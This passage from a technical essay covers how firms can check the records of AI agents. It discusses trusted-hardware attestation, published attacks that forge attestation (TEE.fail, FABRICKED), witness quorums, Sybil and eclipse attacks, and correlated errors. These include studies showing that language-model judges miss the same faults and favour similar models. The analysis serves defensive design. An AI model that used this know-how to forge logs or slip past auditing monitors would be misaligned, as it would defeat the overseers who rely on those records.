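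Ganesan has not yet built the full system. An administrator of A's computer could stop the program, although regular signed messages would reveal the interruption. More seriously, the program records only actions that need a key. A can edit a file on its own computer without a key, and the design marks any record of such an edit as a report from the harness.

Suppose A raised its limit in the settings file just before paying B and lowered it afterwards. B's bank statement would show the 9,000, and the model's provider might have a record of the instruction to pay it, but neither record would show the change to the file. A's operator might have recorded the change in a ledger like the one Dai and colleagues built, but B's firm would have to take the operator's word for what the ledger contained.

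## Can trusted hardware make a node's own attestation enough?

A's operator can falsify the log because the operator controls the machine that keeps it. Hardware designers address this by putting the log, or the key that signs it, in a protected component on A's machine that the operator cannot alter. If this worked completely, A's own attestation would be enough to show that its log is intact, and B's firm would need neither witnesses nor a second record.

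Many server processors already have a trusted execution environment (TEE), which runs a program in an area that the rest of the machine cannot read or change. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that with a TEE, one party runs the chip (often a cloud provider), another secures it (its maker), and a third controls the data (the customer). The TEE can also sign a statement that it ran the program the customer wanted.

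### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is the procedure for making and checking such statements. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe a general architecture for it, called RATS, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The attester is the machine that produces signed evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. If B's firm wants to know which harness A runs, the steps are roughly these:

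1. A component on A's machine hashes the harness as it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The verifier sends A a random number, so that A cannot answer with old evidence.
3. A's chip signs the measurement and the random number with a key that the maker has certified.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one expected for that harness.
5. B's firm, as the relying party, decides whether to deal with A.

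Birkholz and colleagues avoid self-attestation even within one machine. A computer starts in stages, and each stage measures the next before starting it. Evidence about each later stage therefore comes from the one before it, and an outside party, such as the manufacturer, normally vouches for the first stage.

A measurement can reveal that the harness was modified, which no check of hashes can do. If A's operator changes the harness to write 900 for every 9,000, the modified program has a different measurement, and the verifier will reject it. But the measurement identifies only the program, so it is the same whether the log has six entries or three. To link the log to the measured program, the harness can create its signing key inside the TEE and have the chip include the matching public key in the signed evidence. A valid checkpoint then shows that the measured harness signed it, and the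 operator cannot use that key to sign a rewritten chain.

Attestation also doesn't show whether the program works correctly. The unmodified SWE-agent harness that dropped tool calls would have matched the expected measurement.

### A log that can only grow

A much smaller component can stop A from signing two histories. In *Attested Append-Only Memory*, Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007) proposed a trusted log, A2M, with operations for appending an entry, looking one up and reporting the last one, but none for editing or replacing an entry. A2M signs its answers, so everyone who asks about entry 4 gets the same answer, although Chun and colleagues acknowledge that it may still be wrong.

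Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009), in *TrInc*, showed that the trusted device needs little more than a counter and a secret key. The log itself can stay on A's ordinary disk. Suppose the counter stands at $c$, and A asks the device to bind a hash $h$ to a new value $c'$. The device rejects the request if $c'$ is lower than $c$. Otherwise it signs

$$(I,\, i,\, c,\, c',\, h)$$

where $I$ identifies the device and $i$ the counter, and moves the counter to $c'$. For A's log, this works as follows:

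| A's request | Counter before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bind $h_4$, with the payment of 9,000, to 4 | 3 | signed, and the counter moves to 4 |
| Bind $h_5$ to 5, then $h_6$ to 6 | 4, then 5 | signed, and the counter moves to 6 |
| Bind $h_4'$, with 900, to 4 | 6 | rejected |
| Bind $h_4'$ to 6 | 6 | signed, but with 6 as both the old and new value, so it does not count as an entry |
| Bind $h_4'$ to 7 | 6 | signed as entry 7, with the original entry 4 still in place |

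A can also skip numbers. If it moves from 3 straight to 5, the signed statement also covers 4, and A can never add an entry at 4 later. No two statements that advance the same counter cover the same number.

C can detect truncation by requesting the counter's value without advancing it. C sends A a random number, and A must return it in a signed statement that gives the current value, 6. C then knows that the log has at least six entries, so A cannot present the first three as the whole log. In the forward-secure schemes, the verifier needed another way to learn the expected length.

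The device cannot be much simpler than this. To sign $n$ different entries safely, it must tell $n$ situations apart, which takes at least $\log_2 n$ bits of storage. With less storage, it would at some point be in the same state for two different requests and could sign two contradictory entries. For a log of a million entries, the minimum is only 20 bits.

A can still present a split view by creating two counters on one device and using one for the log it shows B and the other for the log it shows C. B and C can prevent this by agreeing in advance which counter belongs to A's log, because the device never reuses a counter's identity. Chun and colleagues likewise treat the trusted log's identifier as part of a machine's public identity.

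The counter also stops A from accidentally signing a different entry 5 after restoring an old backup, although A may still have lost the contents of the entries written after that backup was made.

### PeerReview on trusted hardware

Levin and colleagues found that with a trusted counter, PeerReview's nodes no longer need to forward each other's checkpoints to witnesses. Traffic then grows in proportion to the number of witnesses per node rather than to the square of that number. However, the smart card they used in 2009 was slow, taking between 129 and 230 milliseconds to sign an entry.

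TNIC, the trusted network card that Giantsidi and colleagues designed, is far faster. The card holds the keys and counters, and outgoing messages pass through it. It attaches a message authentication code computed from the message, the next counter value and the card's identity. The receiving card recomputes the code and accepts the message only if its counter value is the next one expected, so it detects dropped, reordered or repeated messages. But each connection has its own counter, so a protocol has to make A send B and C the same attested message to stop it from telling them different things.

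On a real card, an attestation took 23 microseconds, less than half the time comparable software took inside Intel's or AMD's TEE. The researchers also rebuilt PeerReview with one sender, two receivers and a witness that audited the sender after every message. With audits on, the TNIC version handled 3.7 to 5 times as many messages as the versions using Intel's and AMD's TEEs. The audit took 17 microseconds, about a quarter of the total delay. The PeerReview tests ran on ordinary servers with pauses added to imitate the card, so the results are good estimates rather than measurements of a finished system.

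TNIC's other advantage is that its trusted part is small, at 2,114 lines of code. The researchers also checked its protocols with an automated prover. When they instead ran whole database-copying protocols inside AMD's TEE, a relying party had to trust about 2.3 million lines, nearly all of them in the operating system.

Neither TrInc nor TNIC removes the witnesses from PeerReview. The hardware establishes that A has only one history, but a witness still has to replay that history to find out whether A broke its rules. TNIC's general method for converting existing systems excludes nondeterministic programs, so it does not solve the problem of replaying a language model.

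### The maker becomes the second party

Chun and colleagues consider two kinds of faulty machine. If an honest owner's software has been compromised, the owner can set up the trusted component, but if the owner is malicious, someone else has to do it. They list five ways to build A2M, and only two withstand a malicious owner: a separate service run by a trusted provider, and tamper-resistant hardware.

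Both depend on a party outside A's control. The hardware reply is therefore consistent with the main argument against self-attestation, that a verifier needs an input A could not choose. Here that input is a signature from a key that the maker put beyond A's reach. Giantsidi and colleagues have to trust the card's maker, its supply chain and the firm that supplies its design. In TrInc, if the maker issued two devices with the same identity and key, their owner could sign two histories.

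A chip maker has some advantages as the second party. It has no stake in whether A paid 9,000 or 900, and it doesn't have to be online when A writes an entry. It never sees the log, so it cannot leak A's business to a competitor. But a flaw in a processor may last as long as the processor, while B's firm can replace a bad witness in an afternoon.

### False inputs and old copies

A protected component can record only what reaches it. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a TPM, a security chip found in many computers, which collects no measurements itself and relies on another component to supply them. A harness inside a TEE has the same limitation. If A's operator logs in to the bank from another program and pays 9,000, the payment doesn't pass through the harness, so the harness's genuine, attested log has no entry for it. The operator could also give the harness a false delivery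 date, and the harness would record it unchanged.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of protected hardware for AI agents, finds that outside tools and storage are usually outside the protected boundary or only partly within it. Moving the bank credentials inside would help for the same reason as in Ganesan's design, but only if the operator kept no other copy. B's firm would need to confirm that no other copy existed, most plausibly with the bank.

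A TEE protects a program while it runs, but the operator controls the disk where the program saves its data. The operator could copy the saved log after entry 3, let the harness pay the 9,000 and finish, and then restart it with the old copy. Because the copy has a valid signature and the harness has the right measurement, the harness would continue from entry 3 and sign a second entry 4. Engineers call this a rollback, and Forough and colleagues warn that attestation alone does not prevent it. A trusted counter prevents it if the harness checks the counter at every start. Here the saved log would end at entry 3 while the counter stood at 6, so the harness could refuse to continue.

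### Attacks on the hardware

Makers of server processors design TEEs to withstand malicious software, including a malicious operating system. But they generally do not promise protection against someone who can open the machine, which A's operator may be able to do.

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reported that the first two worked only on servers with DDR4 memory, whereas TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false reports for programs running with no protection. Their equipment cost less than 1,000 dollars, whereas earlier work had estimated about 170,000 dollars for such an attack.

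The effects extend to AI systems because NVIDIA's protected graphics processors rely on a TEE in the main processor. The researchers passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a language-model service without any protection. They also showed that a dishonest operator in BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, could profit undetected from other people's pending transactions.

Software attacks have succeeded too. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes one that forged attestation reports from SEV-SNP, the TEE in AMD's server processors. Wilke's dissertation describes an earlier physical attack that forged the same kind of report after brief access to a server's memory modules. Intel's SGX and TDX guard against this physical attack with a check at start-up.

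| Attack | Products affected | Maker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | out of scope for both makers |
| FABRICKED | AMD SEV-SNP, confirmed on Zen 5 | firmware updates for Zen 3, 4 and 5 |

On the physical attacks, Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged, and AMD's notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any mitigation. Tom's Hardware reported that AMD published a fix for FABRICKED in April 2026, eight months after the researchers told the company about the flaw.

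The makers' position is defensible for a cloud data centre, where guards and locked cages keep customers away from the machines. It does little for B's firm, which wants the hardware because it doesn't trust the person who owns the server. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in several commercial systems, which use TEEs to avoid trusting operators even though the makers rely on operators for physical security. Some of these systems now check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only a list of approved processors. Either remedy requires trusting another party to confirm the location.

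None of these attacks targeted a small dedicated device such as a smart card or TNIC's network card. Chun and colleagues assumed in 2007 that physical attacks on tamper-resistant hardware would be too expensive for most purposes. That may still be true of such devices, but the fall in cost from 170,000 dollars to under 1,000 is a reason not to rely on old estimates.

### Chains of agents

Suppose A delegates part of its purchase to D, D uses a tool run by E, and all three use different hardware. B's firm receives attestation from A, A has checked D, and D has checked E. Forough and colleagues report that no current TEE architecture has a built-in way to combine these checks into one conclusion about the whole chain. Whether B's firm can rely on E depends on what each report covers, what A allowed D to delegate, and whether anyone authorised D to vouch for E. A's report might also be an hour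 old by the time E acts.

RATS covers devices made of several parts. In a large network router, for instance, a main unit can collect evidence from the others and pass it to the verifier because they are all parts of one product. Agents from rival firms have no obvious main unit that all of them would accept. The two most common protocols for connecting agents, MCP (to tools) and A2A (to other agents), also do not carry attestation evidence.

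Combining evidence can fail even with only two pieces. Once Chuang and colleagues had broken Intel's attestation, they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own. The NVIDIA attestation was genuine, but nothing reliably linked it to the machine doing the work.

*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) describes another difficulty, which arises when two nodes attest to each other. If A's program contains the expected measurement of D's program, and D's contains that of A's, then updating the value in one program changes that program's own measurement. The other program must then be updated too, and the updates never end. A trusted third party can distribute the values instead, or all nodes can run the same program. Imamura's solution lets each node reconstruct the others' source code and calculate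 their measurements from it. This needs no third party, but competing firms would have to share the source code of their harnesses with each other. It also supplies only the expected values and doesn't determine how far trust should pass along a chain.

### Which claims the hardware supports

How much the hardware establishes depends on whether it only counts entries or also attests to the harness that writes them:

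| Claim about A's log | Trusted counter alone | Trusted counter and attested harness |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | yes, once A has bound the entry to the counter | yes, from the moment the harness writes and binds the entry |
| Same for everyone | yes, if everyone relies on the same counter | yes, on the same condition |
| Complete | no | only for actions that A cannot take without the harness |
| True | no | only if the harness works correctly and receives true inputs |

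As long as the hardware is secure, these results hold against an outsider who reaches A's storage, an intruder who takes over all of A's ordinary software, and a dishonest operator who can change that software but cannot tamper with the chip. Levin and colleagues point out that even someone with full administrative control of the computer cannot make their device sign two histories.

An operator with physical access to an affected server may be able to forge a report, so B's firm should ask where A's server is and who can open it. If it is in a large cloud provider's data centre, A's operator would probably need the provider's help. If it is in the operator's own office, equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars may be enough, which is much less than the disputed payment of 9,000 dollars.

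## How many honest peers does peer verification need?

If B's firm can't rely on a chip in A's office, it needs other nodes to check A's log, and some of those nodes may be faulty too. The number of honest nodes the firm needs depends on whether it wants to detect a split view or prevent one.

### Detection needs one honest witness

One honest witness can expose A if it receives two conflicting checkpoints, such as those from the logs with 9,000 and 900 entries, and has a way to publish them. The other witnesses can't outvote this evidence, even if all of them lie. But an honest witness that has seen only one history has no conflict to report.

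If at most $f$ witnesses are faulty, at least one honest witness has seen any checkpoint that $f+1$ witnesses have cosigned. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes a client that requires this many signatures, and recommends that witnesses publish what they sign. A's operator then can't get such a client to accept a second history without showing it to an honest witness, but someone still has to compare the published records to detect the conflict.

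### Prevention needs overlapping groups

To prevent a split view, relying parties must require so many signatures that two conflicting checkpoints can't both qualify. Say there are $n$ witnesses, at most $f$ of them faulty, and a checkpoint needs $k$ signatures. Two groups of $k$ signers have $2k$ places between them, but there are only $n$ witnesses to fill those places, so at least $2k-n$ witnesses must be in both groups. An honest witness never signs two conflicting checkpoints. If the overlap is always larger than $f$, it always contains an honest witness, and the two checkpoints can't both have qualified. The condition is therefore

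$$2k-n>f, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k>\frac{n+f}{2}$$

Faulty witnesses may also refuse to sign anything. The log can continue without them only if $k\le n-f$. Both conditions can hold only if $n>3f$. Malkhi and Reiter (1998) derived this limit in *Byzantine quorum systems* for servers that store signed data.

With seven witnesses, of which two may be faulty, the choices are:

| Signatures required | Honest witnesses who have seen the checkpoint | Can two conflicting checkpoints qualify? | Can the faulty witnesses block the log? |
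|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | at least 1 | yes | no |
| 4 | at least 2 | yes | no |
| 5 | at least 3 | no | no |
| 6 | at least 4 | no | yes |

If a checkpoint needs four signatures, A can send the checkpoint for 9,000 to two honest witnesses and the one for 900 to two others. The two faulty witnesses sign both, so each checkpoint gets four signatures even though every honest witness followed the rules. If five signatures are needed, the attack fails, even if the honest witnesses can't communicate.

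The four other firms can serve as witnesses for A's log. Any three of their signatures are enough if at most one of the four is faulty. A's own firm can't provide a fifth witness, since that witness would only be a replica.

If more witnesses are faulty than the policy allows, a split view can succeed, but it leaves evidence. With seven witnesses and five signatures required, at least three witnesses must have signed both conflicting checkpoints. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (Freitas de Souza, Kuznetsov and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2021) uses this kind of evidence to identify and remove faulty members. As with A's own contradictory checkpoints, this works only once someone has seen both.

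### Byzantine agreement and trusted counters

Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if the faulty node may do anything, including lie. The limit $n>3f$ is well known from Byzantine agreement, in which $n$ copies of a service, up to $f$ of them faulty, must process requests in the same order. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain why $3f+1$ copies are the minimum when messages can take arbitrarily long. The system must be able to proceed after $n-f$ replies, since $f$ copies may never answer. But the silent copies may be honest and slow, in which case $f$ of the replies may have come from faulty copies. The other $n-2f$ replies outnumber the faulty ones only if $n-2f>f$, which means $n>3f$.

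Witnesses have an easier job than these copies because A alone decides the order of its log. If A sends conflicting checkpoints to different witnesses, it may not get enough signatures for either one, but that is A's own fault.

A log can have thousands of witnesses. Syta and colleagues give an example with more than 3,000, of which 1,000 could collude and still be unable to rewrite the log. In their tests, 8,192 simulated witnesses cosigned a statement in slightly over two seconds on average. Finding thousands of separate organisations to run witnesses would be much harder than collecting their signatures.

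*DuoBFT* (2020), a design for Byzantine agreement, explains that trusted counters reduce the number of witnesses needed. If every witness has such a counter and uses the log's length as its value, even a faulty witness can't sign two checkpoints for the same length. Any two groups of $k$ signers then need to share only one witness, so $k$ just has to exceed $n/2$, and the minimum number of witnesses falls from $3f+1$ to $2f+1$. Tolerating two faulty witnesses takes five witnesses and three signatures instead of seven witnesses and five signatures.

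This saving depends on the hardware. With five witnesses and three required signatures, an operator who extracts the key from one witness's device can sign both histories with it, then get the other two signatures for each history from a different pair of witnesses. *Committee Configuration Optimization for Parallel Byzantine Consensus in a Trusted Execution Environment* (Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes TopBFT, an earlier design by Chen and colleagues that keeps $f$ spare nodes in each group and activates them if the hardware fails, bringing the group back to $3f+1$ nodes.

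As with A's own counter, relying parties must know in advance which counter each witness uses. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) found that the descriptions of two published protocols, Flexi-BFT and Flexi-ZZ, don't explain how nodes verify which counter is in use. *Breaking Fault Lines* (2026) covers networks in which only some nodes have trusted hardware, but its model excludes rollback and side-channel attacks, which a firm must consider if it doesn't trust the owner of a witness's machine.

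### Drawing witnesses at random

To limit its costs, a large network could assign a few witnesses to each log at random, as PeerReview can. If 20 of 100 possible witnesses are faulty and A's log gets five, the chance that all five are faulty is

$$\frac{\binom{20}{5}}{\binom{100}{5}}=\frac{15{,}504}{75{,}287{,}520}\approx\frac{1}{4{,}900}$$

If 40 witnesses are faulty instead of 20, the chance of drawing only faulty witnesses is more than 40 times as high, at about 1 in 114.

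Random draws work much better for detection than for prevention. With five witnesses and a threshold of four, two conflicting checkpoints can both qualify once three of the five are faulty:

| Faulty among the 100 | All five faulty, so no honest witness to detect anything | Three or more faulty, so a split view can qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 in 4,900 | about 1 in 19 |
| 40 | about 1 in 114 | about 1 in 3 |

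With 20 faulty, about a quarter of draws also include at least two faulty witnesses, who can block the log by refusing to sign.

A small risk for one log can add up across a network. If 1,000 logs each draw their own witnesses from the pool with 20 faulty witnesses, the chance that at least one log gets only faulty witnesses is about 19 per cent. With 40 faulty, the expected number of such logs is about nine. Drawing ten witnesses per log instead of five reduces the risk for a single log to about 1 in 94 million with 20 faulty, or 1 in 20,000 with 40.

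All of these figures assume that the assignment is random and that the faults are unrelated to it. An attacker who sees the assignment and then breaks into the five assigned witnesses violates this assumption, as does an operator who can repeat the draw. For example, if the network computes the assignment from A's public key, A's operator can generate new keys until one produces five faulty witnesses. At odds of 1 in 4,900, this takes a few thousand attempts, which a computer can make quickly.

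The network could instead use a random number that A can't choose, but producing one fairly is hard. The cosigning protocol of Syta and colleagues creates one as a by-product, since each signer contributes a secret value. But they warn that a dishonest leader with $f$ accomplices can try up to $2^f$ results (more than a million with 20 accomplices) by deciding which accomplices appear to be offline.

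### One party with many identities

The calculations so far count witnesses, but protection depends on how many separate parties control them. In a Sybil attack, one party presents itself as many. Suppose six honest firms and one dishonest firm form a group of witnesses, and the dishonest firm registers three witnesses under different names. The group appears to have nine members and adopts a policy that tolerates two faults, which requires six signatures. The dishonest firm's three witnesses can sign both of A's histories, so both reach six signatures if three honest firms sign one and the other three sign the other. If the dishonest firm instead registers 12 witnesses, the group appears to have 18 members and requires 12 signatures, all of which that firm can supply.

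*Agentic-SecPBFT* (2026), a security framework for wireless networks, gives a general rule that an attack can succeed once the attacker's identities outnumber the faults the enlarged network is supposed to tolerate.

Fake witnesses also weaken random assignment. If A's operator adds 100 of them to a pool of 100 witnesses, 20 of which are already faulty, the chance that all five randomly drawn witnesses are faulty rises from 1 in 4,900 to about 1 in 13.

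Agents are easy to create in large numbers. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. Running many agents isn't dishonest in itself, but a witness policy that counted each one separately would greatly overcount the parties that had checked a log.

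Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as several, except under unrealistic conditions. A network can try to test whether two identities belong to different parties by giving each a task that a single party couldn't do twice at once, such as a hard computational puzzle. But a party with 100 times the computing power of the weakest acceptable member can pass as 100 members. The network must also test everyone at the same time, or one machine can pass the test repeatedly under new names.

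Existing members could vouch for new ones, but if a newcomer needs $q$ members to vouch for it and $q$ existing members are faulty, those faulty members can admit any number of fake identities.

Detection by gossip is less vulnerable to fake members. Syta and colleagues note that a group of cosigning witnesses can't be open to everyone, whereas anyone can join a gossip network. Even among a thousand fake members, one honest member can expose A, as long as the fake members don't stop it from receiving or publishing A's contradictory checkpoints.

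### Which defences bring back an authority?

Most practical defences rely on someone to decide who counts as a separate party:

| Defence | Main weakness | Who has the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles that all members solve at once | A member with more computers can pass as several | Nobody |
| Vouching by existing members | Enough faulty members can admit unlimited fakes | The existing members |
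| One identity per network address or security chip | An attacker can acquire more of them | The address registry or chip maker |
| Trust spread from known honest members through their contacts | Attackers can target the edge of the network | Whoever chooses the first honest members |
| One certificate per person or firm | Someone has to check each applicant | The issuer of the certificates |

Some systems depend implicitly on an identity authority. Douceur describes a storage system that identified nodes by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that coordinates those addresses. An unrelated proposal for an internet privacy feature would have undermined this way of identifying nodes. Using the keys in security chips similarly makes the chip maker an identity authority, in addition to its role in attestation.

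*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that trusted certification was the solution researchers cited most often, and that Douceur's result makes it the only one that could eliminate the attack. But the survey notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each person one root credential and tying every agent to the person responsible for it. They acknowledge that methods based on state documents or phone numbers are hard to scale. A firm could also get several certificates by registering subsidiaries, so the issuer would have to check who owns each firm.

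Reputation systems try to avoid a single issuer by tracking how members behave. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) reviews the theory behind them, including a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation function can resist fake identities. Some asymmetric functions can resist them, and these may treat particular members differently, for instance by starting from a member the relying party already trusts. The drawback is that new members have to start with little trust. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) adds that classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't deal with an agent whose code changes, so A's good record from last year may belong to a different program.

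*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes a trust protocol that penalises agents whose endorsements come from fewer than three fields of activity. The protocol also carries an operator's past violations over to any new agent the operator registers. It requires two different keys to sign each record of an interaction, on the assumption that this forces an attacker to steal a key. That seems too optimistic, because an operator who runs both agents already has both keys. The protocol's thresholds are rules of thumb from a small system, and how well they work under attack is still an open question.

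### Who chooses the witnesses?

If A's operator can choose its own witnesses, it can choose five friends and doesn't need fake identities. In the system that Syta and colleagues designed, the authority that the witnesses check also defines and publishes the list of witnesses. This is reasonable for a certificate authority whose list comes with every copy of a web browser, where the browser maker and the public can examine it, but less reasonable for A, whose customers may never examine the list. The relying parties should therefore decide which witnesses count. The specification *tlog cosignature* supports this by having each witness sign separately, so that clients can check for a quorum.

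However, the threshold works only if the relying parties use the same list. A single difference between the lists can allow a split view. Suppose B's firm and C's firm each require five signatures from seven witnesses, and their lists share six witnesses. Two of those six are faulty and sign both histories. The other four can split into pairs, with each pair signing a different history, and the one witness unique to each list supplies the fifth signature.

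Different thresholds cause the same problem. If B's firm requires five signatures from the common list and C's firm accepts three, the two groups of signers may share only one witness, which may be faulty. B's stricter policy therefore doesn't guarantee that B sees the same log as C.

A change of membership can create this situation temporarily, since some firms will use the new list before others do. The system by Freitas de Souza and colleagues requires a majority from every pending configuration, so a decision can't rely on the new members alone. Each member also gets a new signing key for the new configuration and is expected to destroy the old one, as in forward-secure logging, so that someone who breaks in later can't sign under the old list.

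### Cutting a node off from honest peers

An attacker who controls C's network connection can defeat gossip without outnumbering the honest witnesses. It can block their messages and let through only those from A and A's accomplices. Researchers call this an eclipse attack. C never receives B's checkpoint, and choosing gossip partners at random doesn't help if C can't reach the honest ones.

Cosigning protects C better because A has to collect the signatures before C accepts the checkpoint. Syta and colleagues explicitly don't assume that the client can reach anyone outside the attacker's control. C can check the five signatures offline, and the attacker can't forge the honest peers' signatures. The attacker can still withhold newer checkpoints, so C also needs a reliable clock and a limit on how old a cosignature may be.

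C must also have obtained the witnesses' public keys before the attack, or through another route, because the attacker could otherwise supply seven keys of its own.

### Admitting members and distributing keys

A threshold therefore works only if there is a way to agree on the members and deliver their keys. Castro and Liskov assume that all copies of the service know each other's public keys, and Syta and colleagues assume the same of witnesses and clients.

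Whoever admits a witness should also check that it holds the secret key for the public key it submits. Syta and colleagues combine thousands of cosignatures into one short signature, which clients check against the product of the witnesses' public keys. Without proof that witnesses hold their secret keys, a dishonest witness could calculate a public key that cancels out an honest witness's key in the product, and then produce signatures that appear to include the honest witness.

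The five firms behind A to E could write the list into their contract and exchange keys when they sign it. Any firm could then refuse a new member that looked like another firm's subsidiary. Reid and colleagues find that the open internet may have no party with the standing to issue identities to everyone. Commercial platforms can issue them to their own agents, but agents that people host themselves have no comparable issuer.

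An authority that only admits members has much less power than A's operator has over A's log. It can admit fake witnesses or leave out honest ones, but it can't sign for an honest witness, and it doesn't need to see any log entries. B's firm can rely on the authority less by also requiring signatures from one or two witnesses it knows directly. This can't make a split view easier to create as long as B's firm keeps the common threshold, but B won't be able to accept new log updates while any of those witnesses is offline.

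## Why might peers fail, or lie, together?

The five firms behind A to E can confirm that none of them owns another, exchange keys in person, and still all run the same witness program. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that this program has a flaw that lets A get signatures for a rewritten log. Every witness would then fail at once, however honest its owner. With 20 faulty witnesses in a pool of 100, the chance of drawing five faulty ones was only 1 in 4,900. The shared flaw is about fifty times as likely, and drawing more witnesses hardly changes the total risk:

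| Witnesses drawn | Chance that all are faulty for separate reasons | Chance that all fail, including the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 98 |
| 10 | 1 in 94 million | 1 in 100 |

To do better, the firms have to keep any one flaw from reaching every witness. If their policy tolerates $f$ faulty witnesses, no single build of the program should run on more than $f$ of them. With seven witnesses and five required signatures, for example, a flaw in a build that three witnesses use is enough for a split view. Preventing a split view requires more than $3f$ witnesses, and therefore at least four builds. The same limit applies to operators, cloud providers and anything else that witnesses share.

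### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Using four builds helps only if they have different flaws. Engineers had proposed making software reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the majority decide each output. Their calculations assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

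Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, without discussing it. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have coincided on only about 126, according to the paper's statistics. On two tests, eight programs failed together. One of the Californian programs failed 97 times, and a program from Virginia also failed on 94 of those tests.

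About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make the same mistakes there. In a witness program, a likely place for such mistakes is the consistency proof for an old log whose length, such as 3, doesn't form a complete tree.

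The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little work experience. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper concluded only that several versions may be less reliable together than the theory predicts, but can still be useful. The program from Virginia failed 2,297 tests, and the Californian one was right on 2,203 of them.

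Cost used to be the main objection to separate builds, since $N$ versions cost about $N$ times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions much cheaper. But if the firms ask one model to write all four witness programs, the programs may share that model's mistakes.

Separate builds also don't protect against an error in the specification they all follow. Knight and Leveson recommend looking for likely common failures and changing the designs to avoid them, as hardware engineers do, instead of hoping that separate teams will happen to differ.

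### When auditors use similar models

Recomputing a hash doesn't require a language model, and any two correct programs will get the same result. But an auditor may need a model to judge whether an entry is plausible, or whether a payment of 9,000 made sense for the task. Two firms might then use models from different companies and still miss the same false entry.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions:

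| Source of answers | Models | Agreement when both models are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

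Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement probably comes from the questions. That makes little difference to B's firm, because it needs the second auditor to catch what the first one missed. A better measure for this purpose also counts the questions that only one model gets wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calculates the share of answer pairs with at least one wrong answer in which both are wrong in the same way.

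Shared mistakes also distort how models judge each other. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer will mark it as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models as judges of other models' answers, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, scored against the correct answers, the smaller Qwen model got 41 per cent right and the Llama model 51 per cent.

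In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, Claude and DeepSeek each detected 49 per cent of the altered agent records. If their misses were independent, the two together would detect about 74 per cent, but if they missed the same records, the second model would add nothing. Finding out requires testing both on records with known alterations. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge against known answers for each model it evaluates. This takes work, and the results may not hold after either company updates its model.

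A firm could also use human reviewers, who may notice different things. But the people in Dai and colleagues' study detected fewer alterations than the models did, so human reviewers would supplement the models rather than replace them. An investigator should also avoid relying on a model that took part in the incident.

### Agents that stop checking each other

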